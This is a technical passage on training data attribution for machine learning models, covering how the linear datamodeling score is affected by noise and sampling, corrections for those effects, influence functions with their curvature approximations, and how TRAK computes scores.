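
Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the predictions. Adding the same number to every score doesn't either, because all the subsets have the same size. In the earlier example, the four training examples A, B, C and D have true weights 2, 1, 0 and −1. The scores 15, 5, −5 and −15 rank all six pairs correctly and would get a perfect LDS. But they predict that removing A lowers the output by 15, when the actual drop is 2, and that removing C raises the output by 5, when it has no effect.

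*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses measures that penalize errors of scale, such as the share of the variance in new outputs that the predictions explain. Those measures suit datamodels because researchers fit datamodels to the outputs of retrained models. The same measures would heavily penalize a gradient-based method whose scores are all too large by the same factor, although its user could correct that with a few retrainings.

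A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that a method finds the most important examples. If the outputs are exactly additive, the Pearson version of the LDS, taken over all possible subsets, equals the correlation between the scores and the true weights across training examples. Suppose ten of 50,000 images have a weight of 1, 10,000 have small weights (half 0.05 and half −0.05), and the rest have a weight of zero. One method gives the ten important images their correct scores and every other image zero, so its correlation is √(10/35), or about 0.53. Another method gives the ten important images zero and every other image its correct score. Its correlation is √(25/35), or about 0.85, because the many small weights together account for more of the variation between random subsets than the ten large ones do.

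Interactions between training examples lower the best correlation that an additive predictor can reach. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* considers questions that a model answers correctly only if its training set contains all of several required facts. With four such facts, each included independently in a random half of the subsets, the best additive predictor has a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the outcome, even without training noise. In the paper's experiment on fine-tuning a model with new facts, a datamodel with interactions explained 67 percent of the variance in new outputs, compared with 58 percent for a linear datamodel.

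### Half of the data or nearly all of it

Two random halves of CIFAR-10 share only about half of their images, so the LDS measures how well scores predict the effects of large changes to the training set. Someone deleting 500 suspicious images needs to predict the effect of removing only 1 percent of the full set. As the duplicates showed, weights that fit random halves may not fit subsets close to the full set. The suspicious images are also not a random sample, and if they resemble one another, the effect of deleting them all may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

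Some evidence suggests that results at one subset fraction also hold at others. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from models trained on half of the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10 and tested them on models trained on 75 percent. The scores still predicted the outputs well, though slightly less accurately, and targets with a high LDS at one fraction tended to have a high LDS at the other. Bae and colleagues tested several methods over a range of fractions and found that their ranking usually stayed the same. But the LDS of every method dropped sharply when the subsets lacked only one training example.

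### Training noise

An LDS computed from actual training runs differs from the ideal value because retrained models vary by chance, attribution scores vary by chance, and the subsets are only a small sample of all possible subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse) analyzes all three causes.

To see the effect of training noise, write the output of one training run on a subset S as F(S) + ε. Here F(S) is the average output over all possible runs on S, and ε is the deviation of this particular run, which averages to zero. Let σ_F² be the variance of F(S) across subsets and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. If experimenters average R independent runs per subset, the variance of the result, f̄, is

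Var(f̄) = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

Let G(S) be the predicted output, with standard deviation σ_G. The noise is independent of the prediction, so it doesn't change the covariance, and Cov(G, f̄) = Cov(G, F). The Pearson correlation is therefore

Corr(G, f̄) = Cov(G, F) / (σ_G √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)) = Corr(G, F) / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance that comes from the data. Dividing by √(1 + λ/R) pulls the correlation toward zero, and using more subsets doesn't help.

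Vary and colleagues estimated λ from large collections of retrained models, which they published along with the code. The models are ResNet-9 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, and GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2. Each was trained on a random half of its dataset. The last three columns of the table give the factor 1/√(1 + λ/R) for different numbers of runs per subset.

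| Task | Subsets × runs | Targets | Median λ | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 × 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 400 × 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 400 × 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The table uses the median λ across targets, so these factors apply to a typical target. The ratio on CIFAR-10 may be high partly because those networks start from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones.

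With the usual five runs per subset, a method whose ideal correlation is 0.5 would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI. Dividing by the factors in the table gives roughly 0.35 and 0.42, which removes about half of the gap. Scores for the same task are also not comparable if the number of runs differs. Bae and colleagues used 20 runs per subset on CIFAR-10, which at the same noise ratio would raise every score by about 20 percent over the five-run protocol. Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are safer, because for any given target the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor.

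The datamodels' rank correlation was 0.32, and the factor for single runs also gives a rough upper limit on how high it could have been. If the networks of Ilyas and colleagues were as noisy as those of Vary and colleagues, even perfect predictions of the average output would have had a rank correlation below 0.5.

The same formula shows why tests with small removals need so many training runs. For additive outputs, σ_F² is proportional to α(1 − α), which is 0.25 when each subset contains half of the data and 0.0099 when it contains 99 percent. If the training noise stays the same, λ is about 25 times larger at 99 percent, so it takes 125 runs per subset to match the reliability of five runs at half size. Experimenters could reduce the noise by fixing the random seed, but they would then be testing predictions about one training run, as *MAGIC* does, instead of the average over runs.

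### Correcting for the noise

With at least two runs per subset, experimenters can estimate the noise variance σ_ε² from the spread between runs on the same subset. They can then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs, Var(f̄), to estimate σ_F², and use this estimate in place of Var(f̄) in the correlation. Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction in 1904.

Without the correction, experimenters with a fixed number of retrainings must choose between more runs per subset to reduce bias and more subsets to reduce sampling error. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best split between the two, their bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings. With the correction, it shrinks with the square root, even at two runs per subset. Halving the bound takes eight times as many retrainings without the correction and four times as many with it.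 On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two runs per subset had much less bias than a plain average of 20 runs.

Researchers may prefer the uncorrected score, which includes noise, when comparing a new result with published ones. Vary and colleagues can reproduce this score from two runs per subset by removing the effect of the noise and then adding back the amount that five runs would leave. Their method needed between a half and a fifth as many retrainings as the standard five-run procedure to reach the same accuracy.

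For very noisy targets, the noise estimate can be nearly as large as the total variance, which would make the corrected correlation enormous. Vary and colleagues therefore never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the measured variance. This floor can leave some of the bias in place for targets where λ/R exceeds 3.

### Noise in the scores themselves

Attribution scores can also vary by chance, because gradient-based scores depend on which trained model supplies the gradients, and TRAK also uses random projections. Averaging scores over an ensemble of E members reduces this noise and raises the LDS. By the same reasoning as before, the LDS is lower than an infinitely large ensemble's by a factor of about √(1 + c/E), where c is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores.

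Vary and colleagues estimate c from the differences between ensemble members and use it to forecast the LDS of larger ensembles. Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured values on all three tasks, except for TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, which needed five members because its scores were noisier.

It makes sense to correct a reported linear datamodeling score (LDS) for training noise in the retrained models, because that noise is a flaw of the measurement. Noise in the attribution scores is a weakness of the method, since anyone who uses scores from a single model gets that noise too. An LDS forecast for a large ensemble therefore describes only what users would get if they trained the extra models.

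### Too few subsets

For a single target, 100 subsets give a rough estimate. The standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.1. Averaging over 2,000 targets reduces such random errors, but it can't remove a bias that affects all targets in the same direction. The sample Spearman correlation has a bias of this kind. Its expected value differs from the true correlation by

3(K − ρ)/(M + 1)

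where K is Kendall's rank correlation, meaning the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. K is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the estimate is usually too small. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.4, ρ is about 0.385 and K about 0.262. The estimate is then on average 0.004 too low with 100 subsets, 0.011 too low with 32 and 0.074 too low with four.

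The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an unbiased version of the estimator in 1948, ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3K̂)/(M − 2), where ρ̂ and K̂ are the sample correlations. Vary and colleagues tested this correction on TRAK scores for CIFAR-10, using the LDS over 300 subsets as the reference. The corrected estimate was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one was with 96. With four subsets, the corrected estimate's typical error was 3.2 percent.

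Those four subsets still required training 160 networks, because the experiment averaged 40 runs for each subset. The researchers found similar improvements with five runs per subset, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

### The Gaussian assumption

The correction for too few subsets requires only that there are no ties. The corrections for noise apply to the Pearson correlation, however, and the LDS uses Spearman's. To convert one into the other, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and average outputs follow a joint normal distribution across subsets. In that case

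Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2)

On CIFAR-10, the data come closer to a normal distribution as more runs go into each average. The fit is worse for the language tasks. On QNLI some departures from normality remain, and on WikiText-2 they grow with averaging, which suggests that the average outputs are not normally distributed.

The practical effect seems small. Across 220 combinations of task, method, number of runs and ensemble size, the difference between the two correlations stayed within 0.006 of what the normal distribution implies. These checks cover three tasks at α = 0.5, so the conversion would need new checks for other subset fractions or very skewed outputs.

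### Other tests and what they reward

Other tests differ from the LDS in cost and in the kind of scores that do well on them.

| Test | Retraining needed | What earns a good result |
|---|---|---|
| LDS | 500 models for all targets and methods | Ranking random subsets correctly |
| Removing top-ranked examples | Up to 1,800 models per method for 100 targets | Finding the examples that support a prediction most |
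| Leave-one-out correlation | Several models for each removed example | Estimating the effects of single examples |
| Mislabel detection | None after training on the flawed labels | Singling out examples that conflict with the rest |
| Retrieval of known sources | None | Finding the texts that annotators marked or experimenters planted |

The brittleness test, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* calls it, removes the top-ranked examples and retrains on the rest, which is nearly the full training set. The result depends only on the highest scores. In the example with ten important images, removing the ten images with the highest scores lowers the output by 10 for the method that identifies only those images, but by just 0.5 for the other method, which has the higher LDS. The test also doesn't penalize a method that gives no negative scores, such as plain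 similarity between images, even though such a method can't identify harmful examples.

The test takes a lot of compute because each method picks different examples to remove for each target, so the retrained models cannot be reused to test other methods. Bae and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining by starting with the smallest removal and stopping once the prediction flipped. The outcome depends on the choice of targets, since fewer removals are needed to flip the prediction for a photograph that networks barely classify correctly.

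Methods can rank differently on the two tests. On CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over ten models, the method Bae and colleagues developed did not have the highest LDS, but removing the examples it ranked highest flipped more predictions than removing those ranked highest by any competing method.

Leave-one-out correlation, which seems the most natural test for influence functions, works in linear regression. For neural networks, a poor result on this test is little evidence against a method, because the noise is usually far larger than the effect of removing one example. On CIFAR-10, under the same assumptions as for the 99 percent subsets, λ is 12,500 times larger for single removals than for random halves. Even a perfect method would then have a correlation of only about 0.02 with measurements that average 20 runs per removal. This may be why Bae and colleagues saw every method's LDS drop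 when the subsets lacked a single example.

Some earlier studies, instead of retraining from scratch, trained the finished model a little longer without the example in question. Bae and colleagues warn that the extra training, rather than the missing example, may cause the measured change, especially if the model had not converged.

To test mislabel detection, experimenters give some training examples wrong labels and check whether a method can find them. A common approach is to rank training examples by their scores for their own outputs, since a network can usually fit a wrong label only by training on that example. The test therefore measures how examples affect themselves rather than how they affect other inputs, which is what the LDS measures. A method that uses the cosine similarity between gradients can't pass this version of the test, because every gradient has a similarity of 1 with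 itself, but this failure isn't evidence about the method's scores for other targets. Conversely, Bae and colleagues note that TracIn has done well at finding mislabeled data although its connection to the effects of retraining is unclear.

Retrieval tests compare the top-ranked examples with known sources, such as the texts that state a fact. They favor methods that match words or meaning, such as BM25, whether or not the matching texts had the most effect on the model. Planted facts make a better test, because experimenters can be more confident that the model learned the fact from the planted texts. Even then, a method can rank those texts highly without predicting how much the output would change if the model were trained without them.

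## Influence functions and their curvature approximations

In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians mostly applied influence functions to small datasets and linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the calculation to larger models. Most later work is about making it usable for networks that violate its assumptions and have too many parameters for exact computation.

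### The derivation

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z for a model with parameters θ. Suppose that training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and call the new minimum θ(ε). The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

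Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂, and the second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the change in the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

By the chain rule, the model output f for a target example changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is this derivative divided by n. Papers differ on the sign and on whether to include the factor 1/n, which does not affect the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

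The training gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and it tends to be largest for examples with a high loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data, so the parameters move farther when the example pulls in a direction where the other examples' losses hardly change. Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters with a logistic regression that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image of a seven appears to help the model recognize a test image of a seven. But many of the harmful training images were also sevens.

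### From a small change in weight to a full removal

The derivative describes an infinitesimal change in weight, but removing an example is a finite change. For example, a model θ fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing the average of the losses ½(θ − zᵢ)² is their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence estimate of the change is −6/5 = −1.2.

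The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five losses, although one of them disappears with the 10. A Newton step corrects this. It starts at the current parameters and jumps to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the remaining loss there. The four remaining losses have a total curvature of 4, so the step is −6/4 = −1.5. This is exact because the loss really is quadratic. The same correction takes the form

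one-step Newton estimate = influence estimate / (1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself supplies. Here h is 1/5, and −1.2/(1 − 1/5) = −1.5. The formula holds for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models. In linear regression without a penalty, the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so the correction is negligible when examples far outnumber parameters and large when they don't.

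The full Newton step needs a new matrix inversion for every group of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) instead adds up the separate Newton-step estimates for the group's members, which keeps the scores additive but misses interactions. Removing the 4 alone leaves the mean at 4, but removing the 4 and the 10 together lowers it to 2, a change of −2. Ordinary influence predicts −1.2, the rescaled version predicts −1.5, and a Newton step for the pair predicts −6/3 = −2.

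Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regression with images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the effects, while the rescaled estimates came close to the results of refitting. If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by about the same factor. This would explain why earlier studies found that ordinary influence ranked removals well even when it misjudged the size of their effects. On photographs of cats and dogs, however, ordinary influence ranked the removed groups incorrectly, while the rescaled version ranked them correctly. The experiments did not include training a deep network, where the Hessian poses further problems.

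### What goes wrong in neural networks

A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining from a new random initialization may lead to a different one. The influence function derivation follows a single minimum as it shifts, so it can't describe a jump to another. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, at a point where the loss may curve downward in some directions. In those directions, the inverse Hessian gives the predicted change the wrong sign.

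The Hessian is also too large. With n training examples and d parameters, it has d² entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 650 trillion entries and take up 2.6 petabytes at four bytes each.

Koh and Liang got useful estimates from a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, even though it had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one target, the predicted and measured changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. To measure the changes, they removed each image and trained the existing network for another 30,000 steps, rather than starting from scratch.

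### Damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation

Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue σ is the curvature in that direction. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ divides its component in each direction by σ, so nearly flat directions get very large weights. Damping adds a constant δ to every eigenvalue. With δ = 0.001, the weight of a direction with curvature 1 hardly changes, the weight of one with curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 500, and a flat direction gets a weight of 1,000 instead of infinity. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² for moving away from the trained parameters. If δ is very large, the curvature no longer matters and the score is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients.

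Damping alone removes negative curvature only if δ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Researchers therefore usually replace the Hessian as well. Write uᵢ for the network's outputs on example i. The Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ∇²uᵢₖ

Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, Bᵢ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and gᵢₖ the first derivative of the loss with respect to output k. The Gauss-Newton approximation, G, keeps the part of the Hessian that contains Jᵢ and Bᵢ and drops the part that contains gᵢₖ. It treats the outputs as linear in the parameters, so all the remaining curvature comes from the loss. G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

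A model with one parameter shows how the Gauss-Newton approximation can differ from the true curvature. Let the output be θ², the correct answer 4 and the loss ½(θ² − 4)². The second derivative is 4θ² + 2(θ² − 4), and Gauss-Newton keeps only the first term. At θ = 1, the true curvature is −2 and the approximation is 4. At θ = 2, where the model fits perfectly, both are 16. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that the dropped term is also small in very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in the parameters during training.

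With both changes, the estimated leave-one-out effect becomes

−(1/n) ∇fᵀ (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where I is the identity matrix. TRAK uses a related formula with randomly projected gradients.

### Iterative solvers

The formula uses the inverse matrix only in its product with the target gradient, s = (G + δI)⁻¹∇f. Iterative solvers can find s by repeatedly multiplying G by vectors, and each multiplication takes roughly as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing G. Once a researcher has s for a target, each training example's score takes one inner product between s and that example's gradient.

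Conjugate gradient finds s by minimizing ½tᵀ(G + δI)t − tᵀ∇f over t. In exact arithmetic it needs at most d iterations, and far fewer give a good approximation. But each iteration goes through the whole training set, and the method works poorly with small random batches.

LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, can use random batches. It extends the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for a between 0 and 1, to matrices. Starting from r₀ = ∇f, it repeats

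rⱼ = ∇f + (I − η(G̃ + δI)) rⱼ₋₁

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a batch and η is a small step size. The results approach s/η. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that these updates are identical to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, applied here to a quadratic problem.

The series converges slowly in flat directions. For a = 0.001 it should reach 1,000, but after 1,000 terms it has only reached 632. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after J iterations acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(ηJ). At η = 0.01, stopping after 1,000 iterations adds about 0.1, or 100 times the damping of 0.001 used above. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), accurate results often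 take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and every new target requires a new run. Still, the code for *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) runs LiSSA on language models with 7 billion parameters, using four A100 processors.

Arnoldi iteration avoids a separate solve for each target. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the curvature matrix, each time subtracting the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors. The resulting vectors span a small subspace that tends to contain the directions of largest curvature, and a small matrix describes the curvature within it. Researchers can then project all gradients into this subspace and divide by the small matrix's eigenvalues. The method ignores everything outside the subspace, including most of the flat directions.

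### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes G practical to invert by simplifying its structure. It first sets every entry of G that links parameters in different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer along the diagonal, so G can be inverted one block at a time.

A block is still large. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. But the gradient for such a layer has a special form. For a single training example, the gradient for the weight from input j to output k is aⱼsₖ, where aⱼ is the value of the input and sₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output before any nonlinearity. An entry of the block is therefore an average, over examples, of a product of two input values and two derivatives. K-FAC replaces this average with the average product of the inputs times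 the average product of the derivatives:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ]

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S, and its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. So K-FAC stores and inverts only A and S, which have a million entries each.

The replacement would be exact if inputs and derivatives were independent. Suppose that a layer has a single weight, and that its input a and derivative s are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the averages of a² and s², which are both 2, and gets 4. If s were instead 0 when a is 2, and 2 when a is 0, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

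Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes errors of this kind. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared component of the gradient in that direction. In the example with one weight, it gives the correct value of 8. With more weights, the eigenvectors can also be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them.

For a network of ten such layers, with 10 million weights in total, the approximate costs are as follows.

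| Method | Numbers to store | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse of G | 100 trillion | 10²¹ operations |
| Exact inverse of each layer's block | 10 trillion | 10¹⁹ operations |
| LiSSA | Tens of millions | Thousands of batch steps per target |
| Arnoldi iteration with 100 directions | 1 billion | At least 100 products with G |
| K-FAC | 20 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, after a pass over the data |
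| EK-FAC | 30 million | As K-FAC, with another pass over the data |

The operation counts show only how the amount of computation grows with size. K-FAC and EK-FAC do this work once per model, after which each new target takes little computation. But unlike LiSSA's errors, theirs don't shrink with more computing time, because they come from the assumed structure.

### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, questioned whether influence estimates work beyond small networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. In other networks trained on the same data, increasing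 the width from 8 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it.

The team then tested larger image classifiers by removing each of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a target. For the MNIST digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small convolutional network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, both trained with weight decay. Weight decay did not always help. For the CIFAR-10 image with the highest loss, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. Each correlation comes from one target and 40 removals, so its standard error is roughly 0.15, and small differences between networks may be due to chance.

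On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one target fell by 0.679. They acknowledge that such changes can obscure the effect of removing one image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity. They split the difference between retraining from scratch and an influence estimate into five parts:

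- The warm-start gap comes from continuing from the trained parameters instead of starting again.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- The non-convergence gap arises because retraining also completes unfinished training.
- Linearization error comes from replacing the model's response with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse product only approximately.

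The mean of the five numbers can illustrate the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stopped at 5 instead of 4. Retraining without the 10 until convergence gives 2.5, a change of −2.5, but −1 of that comes from finishing the training. To exclude this effect, Bae and colleagues define a response for which the trained parameters θˢ are already optimal. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and it minimizes

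(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term uses a Bregman divergence, Dᵢ, to penalize changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error and cross-entropy, this amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels. The second term removes example z, and the third is the damping penalty. In the example, without damping, this response moves the mean from 5 to 3.75. The influence estimate, a linear approximation of the response, moves the mean to 4.

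To compare the two kinds of response, the researchers removed random MNIST training images one at a time. The table shows how the influence estimates of the change in test loss rank-correlate with each of three measurements of that change.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
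| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals per network, the correlations in the first column are indistinguishable from zero, while those in the last column are clearly positive. Across a wider set of tasks, the first three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch.

The high correlations with the PBRF show that linearization and the solver introduce little error. Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that influence estimates would be its first-order approximation, so the correlations do not show that the estimates are useful for predicting the effects of retraining. They argue that the PBRF works as well as retraining for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. Other researchers have adopted it as a standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates of group influence against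 the PBRF instead of retraining, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents it as a remedy for the poor performance of the original formula.

The warm-start gap can't explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found, because they too retrained from the trained parameters. They also report that a check with retraining from scratch gave similar results. Both groups removed single examples, whose effects are easily lost in training noise, so a correlation near zero with one retraining leaves open whether influence functions can predict the average effect of removing many examples. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the earlier experiments and, according to Hong and colleagues, attributes part of the apparent fragility to how researchers tested the estimates.

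### Better inverse products

Tests with the LDS address that question directly. They can also show whether a more accurate inverse product improves the predictions, which it might not, because so many other assumptions fail.

Hong and colleagues tested this on 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, using fully connected networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They retrained about 5,000 networks per setting. The exact Hessian and Gauss-Newton had the highest LDS, followed by the approximation with a separate block for each layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much each step contributes to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

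| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss-Newton approximation loses little accuracy once the network fits its data, as the formula for the term it drops suggests. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC usually adds the most error to the inverse product, but it doesn't always reduce LDS the most. The differences between methods shrank as training went on. The networks were tiny, and the researchers discarded directions with curvature below 0.0001 instead of using damping, so each approximation's share of the error may differ in other settings.

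Wang and colleagues tried to improve on EK-FAC in larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it step by step:

t ← t + η(P + δ′I)⁻¹(∇f − (G̃ + δI)t)

P is the EK-FAC approximation of G, and δ′ is its damping. The last factor measures how far the current answer t is from solving the equation, and the EK-FAC inverse turns this error into a correction. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.001 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.002. For a gradient of 1, the right answer is 1,000, but EK-FAC gives 500. With η = 1 and no damping, three corrections raise this to 750, 875 and then 937.5, which is closer than the plain series came in 1,000 terms. With noisy batches and a step size of 0.01, ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations.

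ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all tests, which covered regression, image classification and a fine-tuned GPT-2. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings with one model, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. The improvement was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA's averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain its low score there. These results weaken the claim that influence estimates are informative only about a response near the trained model, because the LDS compares those estimates with models trained on different data.

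Much of the gain seems to come from directions of low curvature. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Wang and colleagues restricted the scores to directions with curvature above a threshold that they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was markedly lower when they kept only the high-curvature directions. LiSSA reaches the low-curvature directions last, so stopping it early loses much of the information in them. Arnoldi iteration risks the same loss because its subspace favors the directions with the largest curvature.

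## How TRAK computes scores from a few trained models

Like a datamodel, TRAK aims to produce a vector of scores whose sums predict the outputs of models trained on subsets of the data. Park and colleagues replace the trained network with a linear approximation rather than fitting a regression to thousands of retrained models. A formula then gives the effect of removing a training example on this approximation. They average the results over a small number of networks, at most 100 in their experiments. The calculation has five steps.

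1. Linearize the network around its trained parameters.
2. Shorten each example's gradient to k numbers with a random projection.
3. Score the training examples with the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression, leaving out two of its terms.
4. Repeat this for networks trained on different random subsets and average the results.
5. Shrink all scores toward zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

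### From a network to a logistic regression

The Newton formula requires a logistic regression, where the output f is linear in the parameters and the loss on an example with label 1 is log(1 + exp(−f)). Logistic regression distinguishes only two classes. A problem with c classes could be split into c² two-class problems, but that would mean a million of them for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

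Park and colleagues avoid this by tracking the log odds of the correct class, whose probability is p:

f = log(p / (1 − p))

Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), so the cross-entropy loss of the original network is

L = −log p = log(1 + exp(−f))

This is exactly the logistic regression loss for an example with label 1. Every example gets label 1 because f already measures the network's confidence in the correct class. The method therefore needs the correct label of every example, including the target. The wrong classes matter only through their total probability, 1 − p, so a single logistic regression covers any number of classes.

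The output f is still a complicated function of the parameters. The first step replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

f(zᵢ; θ) ≈ f(zᵢ; θ*) + gᵢ · (θ − θ*)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of f for training example i at θ*. The constant terms combine into bᵢ = f(zᵢ; θ*) − gᵢ · θ*, so the right side becomes gᵢ · θ + bᵢ. The result is a logistic regression in which each example has a fixed offset bᵢ and its input is its gradient instead of its pixels or words.

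At θ*, the approximation has the same value and gradient as the network. If the gradient of the training loss is zero there, so is the gradient of the linearized loss. The linearized problem is convex, so θ* minimizes it. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove that the original and linearized problems have the same solution under their assumptions. They also find that linearization and projection can cause large errors, while the Newton formula adds little error.

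The inner product gᵢ · gⱼ measures how similar examples i and j are for the network. Together, these inner products form a kernel, a table of similarities between examples, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is this kernel computed after training, not at initialization.

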